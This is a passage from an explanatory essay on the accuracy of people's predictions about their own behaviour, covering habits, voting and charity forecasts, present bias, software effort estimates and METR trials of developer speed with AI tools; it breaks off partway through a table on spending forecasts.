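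People could allow for their habits if they recognised them, but they tend to explain habitual behaviour in other ways. *Illusory feelings, elusive habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) reports a study in which 112 American college students recorded their coffee drinking as they went about their days, and an online experiment on helping with 809 adults. In both, the strength of people's habits predicted what they did at least as well as their mood and other inner states, but participants emphasised the inner states when they explained their behaviour. They did so even when the researchers paid them for accuracy, and they made the same mistake about other people, so a wish to look good is unlikely to be the main cause.

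A student who thinks she drinks coffee because she is tired will expect to skip it after a good night's sleep. If she drinks it because she walks past the café at nine, she will be wrong. Mazar and Wood studied how people explain their behaviour, not how they predict it, so it is an inference that mistaken explanations lead to mistaken predictions. But it would explain why people trust their intentions so much. They see their past behaviour as the result of what they wanted at the time, and expect what they want now to determine what they do next.

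### Too many visits, too little phone use

Gym members predict more visits than they make, and participants in the American phone experiment predicted less use than their phones recorded. Both groups predicted behaviour closer to what they wanted. A general tendency to overestimate or underestimate amounts can't explain both errors, because they go in opposite directions.

The next table splits each error into parts. The gym figures are percentages of days with a visit, and the phone figures are approximate minutes a day for the control group's first two predictions.

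| | Gym visits | Phone use |
|---|---|---|
| Error about past behaviour | +9 | 0 |
| Change people expected | +9 | −11 |
| Change that happened | +3 | −5 |
| Bias of the forecast | +15 | −6 |

The bias in a prediction equals the error about past behaviour plus the expected change, minus the actual change. Phone users started from the right figure because the researchers had just shown it to them, while gym members relied on memory and overestimated their past visits. Both groups expected to change in the direction they wanted, but changed less than half as much as they expected. The figure for actual change is less reliable for gym members, because the 100 days before the survey may have included more holidays than the four weeks after it.

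Phone users also foresaw most of the gap between the use they wanted and their recorded use, while gym members foresaw less than half of theirs. The reminder of recent use probably helped phone users, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the graph of past visits did not improve gym members' forecasts. Each gym visit also takes a separate effort, whereas phone use continues unless something stops it. A phone user who makes no effort to change her use will end up near her usual figure, which she has just read on the screen.

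Koehler and Poon's account explains why both errors are in the direction people want. It can also explain an odd result from the phone experiment, in which people with time limits predicted *more* use than their phones recorded. A time limit makes an intention easier to carry out, and people tend to neglect that ease when they predict their behaviour.

This account explains the effects of payments less well. The Berkeley participants greatly overestimated what a small payment would do, and the phone users slightly underestimated the effect of theirs. The Midwestern members got it about right, as predicted and actual attendance were both 10 percentage points higher among those who received payments than among those who didn't. The account could be made to fit by assuming that payments strengthen intentions at Berkeley and make them easier to carry out elsewhere, but an account that can be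 adjusted to fit any result doesn't predict much. The Berkeley participants hardly ever went to a gym, so inexperience may be a simpler explanation for their overestimate.

Habit is a second explanation for the same two errors, since unchanged surroundings keep producing the old behaviour, whether that is picking up the phone or driving straight home from work. Both explanations can be true, but they can be tested separately. If current intentions inflate forecasts, people should predict more gym visits on the first of January than in the middle of March, even when both forecasts are for the same week in April. If habits keep people from acting on their intentions, forecasts of change should be most accurate for people who have just moved house or started a new job, because they have left the places that used to trigger the old behaviour.

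## Voting and giving: predicting oneself and predicting others

Voting and buying a flower for charity are yes-or-no acts, so a plain yes-or-no prediction of either can only be right or wrong, whereas a gym member's forecast of how many visits they will make can be slightly or badly wrong. Most people also approve of voting and giving, so they have a reason to expect themselves to do both.

### How sure people are of their own actions

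In 1990 Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross reported that students were overconfident when they gave probabilities for their own actions over the coming months. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* combines their results with those of a companion project and puts the overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 percent, across more than 10,000 predictions people made about themselves and others. If that means percentage points, people who were 80% sure on average would have been right 65 to 70% of the time.

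Flattering beliefs about oneself can't fully explain overconfidence, because people are overconfident about others too. In the companion project, *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990), people predicted which of two ways a particular peer would respond to a situation and said how likely their prediction was to be right.

Vallone and colleagues found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy when a prediction went against the base rate. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 students drop a course. Six of those 10 had predicted they would, but so had 9 of the 90 who stayed. Only 6 of the 15 predictions of dropping came true (40%), compared with 81 of the 85 predictions of staying (95%). If every student was 80% sure, those who predicted staying were too cautious, and those who predicted dropping were twice as confident as they should have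 been. Students could make this mistake by basing their confidence on how firm their plan feels and forgetting how few people drop courses, even if they aren't especially boastful about unusual plans.

### Better forecasts of classmates

People typically believe that they are more likely than their peers to do kind and generous things. They can't all be right, but the belief alone doesn't show whether they think too well of themselves or too badly of others. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) tested which it was by comparing people's predictions about themselves and their peers with what people did. They asked students in a large class at Cornell University about a charity flower sale four weeks away, and in a later study they asked another class about a presidential election.

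| | Predicted it of themselves | Predicted share of peers | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying flowers for charity | 83% | 55% | 43% |
| Voting for president | 90% | 75% | 69% |

The students overestimated their own good behaviour far more than that of their peers, which they overestimated only slightly. Epley and Dunning found similar errors when students predicted how much they would donate and whether they would volunteer for a long experiment so that a little girl could do a short one. According to the British Psychological Society, people also overestimate how likely they are to cooperate with another person when money is at stake.

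However, students had to answer yes or no about themselves but gave a percentage for their peers. A student who thinks she has a 75% chance of voting will round up and say yes. If 90 of 100 students each have a 75% chance of voting and the other ten have almost none, 90 will predict that they'll vote and about 68 will, even though nobody has misjudged their chances. Giving a percentage for peers doesn't require rounding. Rounding could therefore explain most of the error about voting, but it's a much less likely explanation for the error about buying flowers. Even if every buyer had said yes, only 43 of every 83 students who said yes would have bought flowers, or 52%. For rounding to explain that gap, nearly everyone who said yes would have to have thought their chance of buying was about even.

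A good estimate for the whole class also doesn't show which students will buy flowers. Suppose that in a class of 100 with the same percentages, 41 of the 43 buyers had said they would buy and the other 2 had said they wouldn't. This invented split lets us compare four ways of forecasting by their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Chance given to each student | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
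| The student's own answer | 100% for yes, 0% for no | 0.440 |
| The classmates' estimate | 55% for everyone | 0.260 |
| The actual share of buyers | 43% for everyone | 0.245 |
| The student's own answer, corrected | 49% for yes, 12% for no | 0.225 |

The students' own answers are the worst forecast if taken literally. But students who said yes were four times as likely to buy as those who said no, and the best forecast keeps that difference while lowering the overall predicted rate of buying. The forecasts in the last two rows use the sale's actual results, so a real forecaster would have to take those figures from an earlier sale.

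Predictions from peers who know the students can also help distinguish one student from another. In *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction*, Helzer and Dunning report that self-predictions and peer predictions correlate equally well with later outcomes, but peer predictions are more accurate because they are less overoptimistic. They explore the explanation that people give more weight to aspirations when predicting themselves and to past achievement when predicting others, much as gym members give their intentions too much weight.

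Who predicts better also seems to depend on the behaviour. MacDonald and Ross (1999) found that college students were better at predicting how long their roommates' romantic relationships would last than how long their own would. Shrauger and colleagues (1996) found that people may predict some of their own mundane behaviour more accurately than their peers do. Self-knowledge presumably helps most with things like what someone usually eats for breakfast, because she has plenty of experience and little reason to flatter herself.

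People may also fail to use what they know about others when predicting their own behaviour. The British Psychological Society describes research by Balcetis and Dunning (2011) in which people had some idea how a situation would affect their peers' behaviour but didn't apply it to themselves. For example, a student might expect fewer classmates to stop at the flower stall if it's raining, but think she's just as likely to buy flowers herself.

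### Foreseeing other people's lapses

When people predict a date or an amount of work, they don't have to round a probability to a yes or a no. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, asked 57 students on the first day of an accounting course at the University of San Francisco to predict when they, their classmates or both would email the instructor the name of a company to analyse. The deadline was almost ten weeks away, but students had a good reason to email early because no two could have the same company.

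On average, students expected to send their own choice 22 days before the deadline and their classmates to send theirs 9 days before it. They actually sent their choices an average of 7 days before it, and 26% were late. The survey was anonymous, so Fedyk couldn't match each student's prediction with the date they sent their choice.

The students' estimates for their classmates were close only on average. Half expected the typical classmate to write no more than a day before the deadline, while others gave much earlier dates. Outsiders aren't always this realistic. In Buehler and colleagues' computer experiment, observers expected individual students to finish later than they actually did.

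Fedyk then ran a four-week online experiment with a deliberately tedious task. Participants watched characters appear on a screen and pressed a key whenever an asterisk appeared. Each one-minute round paid between 10 and 30 cents. Once a week, participants chose how many extra rounds to do, up to 70, both for that day and for later weeks. At each session, the computer picked one of the choices a participant had made for it, either that day or in an earlier week, and the participant had to do that many rounds immediately.

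The 198 people who finished the experiment chose an average of 30.0 rounds when they would do the work later and 26.5 when they had to do it immediately. Economists call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, in this case the tedium. Participants who predicted their own later choices expected almost no change. Those who predicted other people's choices expected a drop from 28.3 rounds to 27.0, less than half the actual one.

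In the published version (2025), Fedyk measures present bias with β, the weight people give to later costs and benefits compared with immediate ones. A β of 1 means no present bias. The participants' β was 0.82, but they thought other people's was 0.87 and their own was 1.03. By this measure, they foresaw nearly three quarters of the present bias in others and none of it in themselves. People with a bigger gap between the two beliefs also tended to be more overoptimistic about how much they would enjoy the task and how much time they would have, compared with others.

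Paying people for accurate self-predictions could have changed their behaviour, because a participant who had predicted 30 rounds might do 30 just to collect the bonus. Fedyk therefore paid only about half of the participants for accuracy, at most 40 cents for each correct prediction, and the two groups made similar predictions. Another 166 people signed up but didn't finish. They may have been the worst at predicting how dull they would find the work, but adding the available answers from those who quit partway didn't change the results.

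### Voters and the official record

American states record who voted in each election, and many make these records public. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) matched such records to surveys from three elections, with 29,403 interviews in total.

The surveys differed in ways that affect the results. Before the 2008 presidential election, interviewers asked people to predict their chances of voting. Callers in New Jersey in 2009 asked "Do you plan to vote?" or a close variant, and callers in Wisconsin in 2011 asked "Do you intend to vote?", so both measured something closer to an intention. The New Jersey callers also spoke only to Black and Hispanic people who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. People who vote in only some elections are unusually hard to predict.

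The next table, calculated from Rogers and Aida's figures, covers only people who gave a clear answer, not those who said "probably", "50-50" or "don't know". The last column shows how many predictions would have been wrong if everyone had predicted the outcome that turned out to be more common.

| | Said they would vote | Voted | Wrong answers | Wrong if all predicted the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
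| President, 2008 | 97.9% | 86.0% | 14.2% | 14.0% |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 73.6% | 41.5% | 47.6% | 41.5% |
| Wisconsin, 2011 | 89.5% | 78.2% | 19.6% | 21.8% |

In the presidential election, trusting each person's answer was no better than assuming that everybody would vote. In New Jersey it was worse than assuming that nobody would, though a forecaster would have needed to know in advance that most of these people wouldn't vote. The New Jersey result can't be explained by people rounding their chance of voting to a yes or no. If people say yes whenever they think they are more likely than not to vote, at least half of those who say yes should vote, but only 45.8% did.

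In Wisconsin, about 696 people who said they would definitely vote didn't, and about 187 who said they wouldn't vote did. These errors partly cancelled, so the predicted number of voters was only 509 too high even though 883 people were wrong. Comparing only the totals would have missed more than 40% of the errors.

### Saying no and voting anyway

Researchers had long known that many people say they will vote and then don't, but the opposite error was less familiar. In 2008, 55% of the 201 people who said they didn't think they would vote did vote. So did 67% of the 417 people who said their chances were 50-50, about 17 percentage points above their stated probability. In Wisconsin, 45% of the people who answered "50/50" voted, which is close enough to 50% for chance to explain the difference.

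The 55% is probably too high for the public as a whole. Rogers and Aida could include only people they found in a voter file, so they missed many who weren't registered. Most of those people would have been right to say they wouldn't vote.

Some people who voted after saying they wouldn't may have said no to get off the phone or to show their disgust with politics. Others may have meant it until a friend or a campaign changed their minds. Rogers and Aida point out that this second group should be larger in an exciting election, and the presidential election had the highest share of people who said no and voted. But people of all kinds were more likely to vote in that election, so the comparison is weak evidence that people changed their minds. Distance from the election doesn't seem to explain the wrong predictions, because the 2008 surveys took place over about five months and predictions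 didn't become more accurate as election day approached.

People's voting records were a better guide to whether they would vote than their own predictions. This table shows the percentage who voted, by their prediction and by how many of two earlier elections they had voted in.

| Earlier votes | 2008, "almost certain" to vote | 2008, don't think they will | Wisconsin, "definitely" | Wisconsin, "will not vote" |
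|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 32% | 56% | 16% |
| One | 80% | 54% | 80% | 46% |
| Two | 94% | 76% | 92% | 82% |

In both elections, regular voters who said they wouldn't vote were more likely to vote than people with no record of voting who were sure they would. Predictions that went against a person's history were much less reliable than those that agreed with it, as with the students dropping a course. Some of these groups are small, though. Only 70 people in the 2008 surveys had voted in both earlier elections but said they wouldn't vote this time.

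People's answers still helped to predict who would vote. In every row, people who said they would vote were more likely to do so than people who said they wouldn't, and in Wisconsin the difference was largest among those with no voting record. Rogers and Aida measured how well answers and voting records explained who voted, allowing for age and gender. On a scale where 100% would be perfect, answers scored 4.0% in 2008, voting records 10.8%, and the two together 12.3%.

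Asking people about their past voting barely changed the accuracy of their predictions, though most remembered whether they had voted and could have used that record to predict better. In Wisconsin, 80% correctly recalled whether they had voted in an election a few months earlier. Rogers and Aida had callers ask a random half of the respondents about that election before asking for a prediction. In that half, 80.4% of the predictions were correct, compared with 80.3% in the other half. Recalling past assignments didn't help the students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment much either, until they also had to link the past to their forecast.

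The phrase "misleadingly unbiased" in Rogers and Aida's title refers to who votes, not how many. In 2008, 58% of actual voters were registered with one of the two main parties, compared with 42% of non-voters. The figure was 56% both among people who said they would vote and among those who said they wouldn't. A pollster using only the predictions would conclude that voters and non-voters hardly differ. The difference disappears because some groups are more likely than others to say they will vote and then stay at home. This was true of 21% of Black respondents, compared with 13% of white respondents, and of younger people more often than older ones. A poll that includes everyone who says they will vote will therefore give these groups too much weight.

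Some people who say they will vote seem to know that they might not. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers and colleagues (2016) had campaign callers listen to people's answers and rate how likely they were to vote. In a study of 4,463 people, most of those who said they would vote didn't, but those whom callers had rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. A second study traced the callers' success to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. Researchers who record only a yes, and not how hesitantly it was said, therefore lose some of what people know about themselves.

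### When asking changes what people do

Asking people to predict their behaviour can change it. This is called the question-behaviour effect, and the comparisons so far have assumed that it didn't occur. In 1980, Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When the real request came later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't made a prediction. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing", because people who predict too many good deeds then do more of them. He thought that people who make a prediction imagine themselves doing the thing and think of reasons for it.

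Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tested the idea on 60 registered students at Ohio State University. The night before the 1984 presidential election, they phoned the students and asked whether they knew where and when to vote, telling anyone who didn't. They then asked a random 32 whether they expected to vote, and all said yes. According to county records, 26 of the 32 voted (81%), compared with 16 of the 28 who weren't asked (57%). Four more students, two in each group, claimed to have voted elsewhere.

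A 24-percentage-point difference from one question could decide many elections, but the sample was tiny, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 47 points. Greenwald and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant at the usual level after a standard correction for small samples. Their other experiment, on registering to vote, found a smaller difference that could easily have been due to chance. The callers in the voting experiment also asked students who predicted they would vote to give their most important reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting from the effect of giving a reason.

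Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the voting experiment with a larger sample in 2003 and found no effect on turnout. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, generally find a small average effect across different kinds of behaviour. They also find signs of publication bias, with positive results more likely to be published.

Publication bias can make a small effect look very large when experiments are small. Suppose asking people to predict whether they will vote raises turnout by 3 points, from about 60%, and researchers run 100 experiments with 30 people in each group. With groups that small, a difference has to be about 25 points to reach statistical significance. Only about four of the 100 experiments would find a significant increase. If journals published only those four, readers would think the effect was at least eight times its true size. Detecting a 3-point effect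 reliably would take more than 4,000 people in each group.

The New Jersey survey was closer to that size. As part of another experiment, its callers asked some people whether they planned "to vote" and others whether they planned "to be a voter". Rogers and Aida report that turnout was 1.2 points higher with the second wording. The callers asked everyone one question or the other, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of asking. By a rough calculation, it could also be due to chance. Still, a 1.2-point effect from a short phone call is much easier to believe than a 24-point effect.

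### Scoring a prediction that changes the outcome

If asking people to predict their behaviour changes it, the predictions can be scored in two ways. In Sherman's experiment, 49% of people predicted that they would help and 31% then agreed to, so the predictions were 18 points too high. But only 4% of the people who hadn't made a prediction agreed to help, so the predictions were 45 points too high as forecasts of what people would have done without making one.

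Which of these errors matters depends on the purpose of the prediction. If a charity phones its supporters to ask whether they would help and then sends a collector, the 18-point error is relevant, because the charity wants to know how the people it phoned will behave. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people to forecast the behaviour of millions should consider the 45-point error, because the forecast is about people nobody has phoned.

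Measures of calibration can also be misleading when making a prediction changes behaviour. Suppose that each person in a group has a 60% chance of voting but predicts 80%, and that making the prediction raises the chance to 80%. The predictions are then perfectly calibrated, even though each person overestimated by 20 points how likely they were to vote without making one.

The effect could also have made the forecasts that Epley and Dunning's students made about their peers more accurate. The students predicted that 55% of their classmates would buy flowers, and 43% did. If being asked about the sale prompted some students to buy, fewer than 43% would have bought without being asked, and the 55% estimate would have been further off. We can't tell from the percentages whether this happened.

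To find out, researchers need a control group that makes no predictions, like the one planned for the Douyin trial. Voter files make this fairly easy, because they cover people who have never spoken to a researcher. It's harder with phone use or private donations, because people usually have to agree to be recorded, and someone who knows a researcher will see her donations may give more, whether or not she has predicted anything.

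## Software developers' estimates of their own working time

Software developers predict their own working time far more often than students predict when they'll finish a thesis. Their employers turn these estimates into prices and deadlines, and many companies record the hours the work takes. If practice were enough to make people good at predicting their own behaviour, developers should be good at it.

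Software developers mostly estimate their working time by judgement. In *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen found that software projects use expert judgement more often than any other estimation method. In *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, he argues that nobody understands well how developers turn their knowledge of a task into an estimate in hours.

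### Small tasks and large projects

In their book, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give an average error of 20–30% across the many kinds of work they had reviewed in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012). They found no general tendency to underestimate software work either, despite its reputation for running late. Most of the data came from small tasks, for which estimates were typically about right or too high. Among projects of at least 100 hours, the median overrun was about 20%.

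Both results can be true of the same developer. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each with an 80% chance of taking 10 hours and a 20% chance of taking 20. If she gives the most likely time for each task, she is right four times out of five. But her total of 100 hours is too low, because the project takes 120 hours on average and has only an 11% chance of finishing within 100. She judged each task correctly, but adding up the most likely times leaves out the chance of overruns, and in this example no task can finish early to offset them.

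Large projects also need more people, who have to spend time coordinating. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which teams predicted the total working time they would need to build a Lego model. Teams of two predicted 23 minutes and took 36, while teams of four predicted 30 and took 53. The larger teams allowed for some extra coordination, but not enough.

Whether developers seem to underestimate large tasks depends partly on whether size is measured by actual or estimated time. *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024*, a 2024 post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that in almost all datasets of short tasks, developers underestimate the shorter ones and overestimate the longer ones. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen expect the opposite, and their comparison of 13 studies suggests why. All seven that measured a task's size by its actual time or cost found that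 people underestimated larger tasks more, while those that used the predicted figure found little or no underestimation. This is regression to the mean, which also made the errors of heavy and light phone users seem to reverse when the users were sorted by their estimates. It would produce the blog post's pattern too if its datasets sort tasks by their estimates.

Recorded task times can also make developers look like better forecasters than they are. The Shape of Code points out that these times usually come from the developer, who tends to round them to figures such as 30 or 60 minutes. A developer who estimated an hour and worked for 52 minutes may well record an hour, which makes her estimate look perfect. She can also make the work fit the estimate, by polishing the code if she is early or skipping some tests if she is late.

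### Ranges that are too narrow

Planners often ask developers for a range as well as a single number, such as a minimum and maximum that the developers are 90% sure will contain the actual hours. Jørgensen wrote in a 2014 summary of the research that such ranges contain the actual hours about 60 to 70% of the time.

If errors follow a bell curve, a range that includes 65% of outcomes must be made about 1.8 times as wide to include 90%. People may not realise that they need so wide a range. For a developer whose estimates are off by 25% on average, a range of 25% either side would include the outcome only about 58% of the time, though she might think it safe. To reach 90% she needs about 52% either side, so her range for a 40-hour estimate should run from 19 to 61 hours rather than from 30 to 50.

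Knowing more about the work doesn't seem to improve estimates. In *Better Sure Than Safe?* (2004), Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken-Østvold found that people with a technical background were more confident in their estimates, but the ranges they gave were no better.

People may not believe their own 90% ranges. Teigen and Jørgensen tested this with general-knowledge questions in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005). The ranges were about equally wide whether the instructions called for high or low confidence. When people then judged how likely such a range was to contain the right answer, they sometimes gave a "90%" range a chance of 50% or less, and the share of ranges that did contain it was lower still. They seem to have chosen ranges that sounded informative and paid little attention to the percentage.

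This suggests giving developers the range and asking them for the probability. A manager could ask "how likely is it that this will take more than 60 hours?", and the developer could answer by recalling how often similar tasks had taken that long. In a study published in 2004, Jørgensen tried this question format in two software companies. The companies asked for the usual minimum and maximum on 47 projects and used the new format on 23, and he concluded that the new format gave a more realistic picture of the uncertainty. But the samples were small. With 23 projects, chance alone could easily move an 80% hit rate by 16 percentage points in either direction.

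Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) had people assign a probability to every possible interval, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. For a programming task, a developer might give a 5% chance to less than 10 hours, 25% to 10–20, 30% to 20–30, 20% to 30–40, 15% to 40–60 and 5% to anything longer. Excluding the first and last intervals leaves a 90% range of 10 to 60 hours, which she might never have given if asked only for a minimum and a maximum. The method makes her consider outcomes she thinks unlikely before she rules them out.

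In three experiments, the method made people's ranges considerably less overconfident. But people mostly estimated quantities such as future temperatures, not their own behaviour. Unlike someone predicting the weather, a developer predicting her week has a plan for it, and she might put too little probability on the long intervals for the same reasons that students predict early finishing dates.

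### Slower with AI, and sure of being faster

In early 2025, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial that tested what developers know about their own speed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were public and averaged over a million lines of code.

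The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, so the results concern tools that are now well out of date.

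Developers reported their own working times, but most also recorded their screens. In the tasks with usable recordings, AI increased working time by 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' reports, so misreported times can't explain the increase.

| Change in working time with AI | |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
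| Measured | +19% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |

The developers expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, but it slowed them down. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them a fifth. The estimate of how much longer they took is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their belief afterwards was wrong by 22 percentage points.

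Yet the developers were good at predicting how long their ordinary work would take. The next table compares their forecasts with the actual times, which are rough calculations from the published averages.

| | Average forecast (minutes) | Average actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without AI | 106 | about 101 |
| Tasks with AI | 87 | about 135 |

The average forecast was about 5 minutes too high for tasks done without AI and about 48 minutes too low for tasks done with it. The AI tasks took 34 minutes longer on average, partly because they happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this difference when they estimated a slowdown of 19%.

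Developers were also good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it. They had some idea of where AI would help, since it didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they misjudged its overall effect, even though most had already used AI for tens or hundreds of hours. Fewer than half, however, had used Cursor before.

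Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster. They had no way to observe this, because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. If they were right, tasks that took 135 minutes with AI would have taken about 169 minutes without it, but they had forecast 116 minutes for those tasks without AI. They may have blamed the overruns on the tasks rather than the tool, much as students blame each late essay on a one-off event.

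Comparing their own recorded times with and without AI would not have helped the developers much either. Each did about 15 tasks, which varied so much in size that the two averages could easily differ by a third through chance. The slowdown became clear only when the data from all 16 developers were pooled.

The developers may also have underestimated their working time with AI because the work felt easier. In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. But other developers noticed no difference in effort, and the trial didn't test whether effort affected their estimates.

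Developers could have been partly right if AI led them to do more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though that difference could be due to chance, and more code isn't necessarily more work done. But those who said their tasks had grown with AI were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

### What METR measured later

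The 19% slowdown is out of date as a measure of AI's effect. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI than on tasks without it (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

The true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Some also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure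 by how much.

METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by assigning everyone the same task. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

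People's own estimates are higher than anything the trials measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks that would have taken a long time without it but don't matter much, such as making an elaborate chart of their data. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable, while developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it at that time. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both figures could be right.

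METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made their estimates more realistic. Or they may have overcorrected, like the overconfidence researchers who became underconfident about general-knowledge questions. Nobody measured the staff's actual gains, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

### Clients, anchors and rewards

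Developers often give estimates to clients who are hoping for a low number. Hearing any number can pull an estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a typical experiment, people first say whether a task will take more or less time than a given figure, and then estimate the time themselves. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that the estimates reliably move towards the figure, and that even digits from a phone number can have an effect. Warning people to ignore misleading information doesn't help much, and they often don't notice its influence. This would make sense if developers don't know how they arrive at their estimates.

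Anchors can be implicit in how a question is worded. When Jørgensen asked 74 software professionals to estimate two tasks, those who answered in hours gave averages of 45 and 224 hours, while those who answered in workdays gave the equivalent of 88 and 335 hours. People may infer from a question about days that the task is large. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation* that asking how much work fits into a given number of hours produces much lower estimates than asking how long the work will take. They attribute this to anchoring too.

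Irrelevant information may affect estimates less when the estimate matters. In one experiment, developers who read a description padded with irrelevant text gave a median estimate of 90 hours, compared with 66 for those who read the short version. But when software companies received either a short or a much longer version of the same specification, their median estimates were about the same. A suggested number can also raise estimates as readily as lower them, so this anchoring effect explains a general tendency towards low estimates only if clients mostly suggest low numbers.

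Rewards can favour low estimates and narrow ranges even when developers know these are unrealistic. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that people take precision as a sign of competence. A garage that says a repair will take between one and ten hours sounds incompetent, even if that is the honest answer. The bias can reverse when being late has bad consequences. For example, people tend to overestimate when an underestimate would leave an angry customer waiting for food.

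Clients can also create overruns just by choosing the cheapest offer. Suppose five developers would each need 100 hours for a job, and their estimates are right on average but typically miss by 25 hours. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 64 hours, so a client who always picks the lowest bidder will see jobs overrun by about 36 hours on average, even though none of the developers tends to underestimate.

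The developers in METR's first trial chose their own tasks, earned $150 an hour however long they took, and were not selected for promising to be quick, so neither clients nor rewards explain their inaccurate forecasts. They may have anchored on earlier experiments, which had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster at artificial programming tasks. The economists and machine-learning experts could also have known those results, and their forecasts were even further off.

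## Ways of asking that reduce the error

Software developers gave much lower estimates when asked for hours than when asked for workdays. If wording can change a forecast that much, some wordings may make it more accurate, and researchers have tested several.

A question can reduce the error by changing either what people predict or what they do. Suppose a student predicts that she will finish an essay in five days, but she would normally take seven. One question might lead her to predict seven days, and another might lead her to finish in five. Either would remove the error, but only the second gets the essay done sooner. To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to assign people to different questions at random, then compare both the groups' predictions and their behaviour.

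### Listing the parts

In 2004, Kruger and Evans asked people to list all the steps of a task before predicting how long it would take, a method psychologists call unpacking. For formatting a document, the steps included adding italics, punctuation and special characters. People who listed the steps predicted longer times and underestimated less. According to a Colby College summary, Forsyth and Burt (2008) also reduced underestimation by having people estimate each part separately and add up the times.

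Adding up estimates of the parts may work partly by accident. People tend to answer in round numbers, and they overestimate very short tasks, such as buying a stamp. Suppose a job has five parts that take 9 minutes each. A woman who would have guessed 30 minutes for the whole job guesses 10 minutes for each part. Her total of 50 is much closer to the true 45, but only because she rounded up each part, not because she learned anything about the job.

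Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin cite two studies from 1997 in which similar methods didn't help. They also report that unpacking has less effect when a task has few parts, when the parts seem easy, or when the task is far in the future. Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found that this didn't reduce the planning fallacy. On a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthens time estimates only when the uncertainty comes from chance events rather than gaps in knowledge. Carney had not yet compared the estimates with actual times.

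Kruger and Evans studied only tasks whose duration people already underestimated, so any question that lengthened the forecasts could have seemed to improve them. Peetz, Buehler and colleagues (2015), in *Bigger Not Better*, tested unpacking on spending, which people don't always underestimate. They asked students to "list as many details of the next week as you can think of", with every expense and its price, and then to predict their total spending. A control group made the same list after predicting. Other students did this for a weekend, a holiday, or a single event such as a dinner or a concert. The table shows average amounts in local currency.

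| | Predicted | Spent | Bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week, predicted first | 83 | 131 | −48 | 0.77 |
| Week, listed first | 170 | 173 | −3 | 0.58 |
| Week (second study), predicted first | 112 | 150 | −38 | 0.41 |
| Week (second study), listed first | 179 | 180 | −1 | 0.71 |
| Weekend, predicted first | 60 | 73 | −14 | 0.80 |
| Weekend, listed first | 117 | 79 | +38 | 0.19 |
| Holiday, predicted first | 416 | 489 | −73 | 0.72 |
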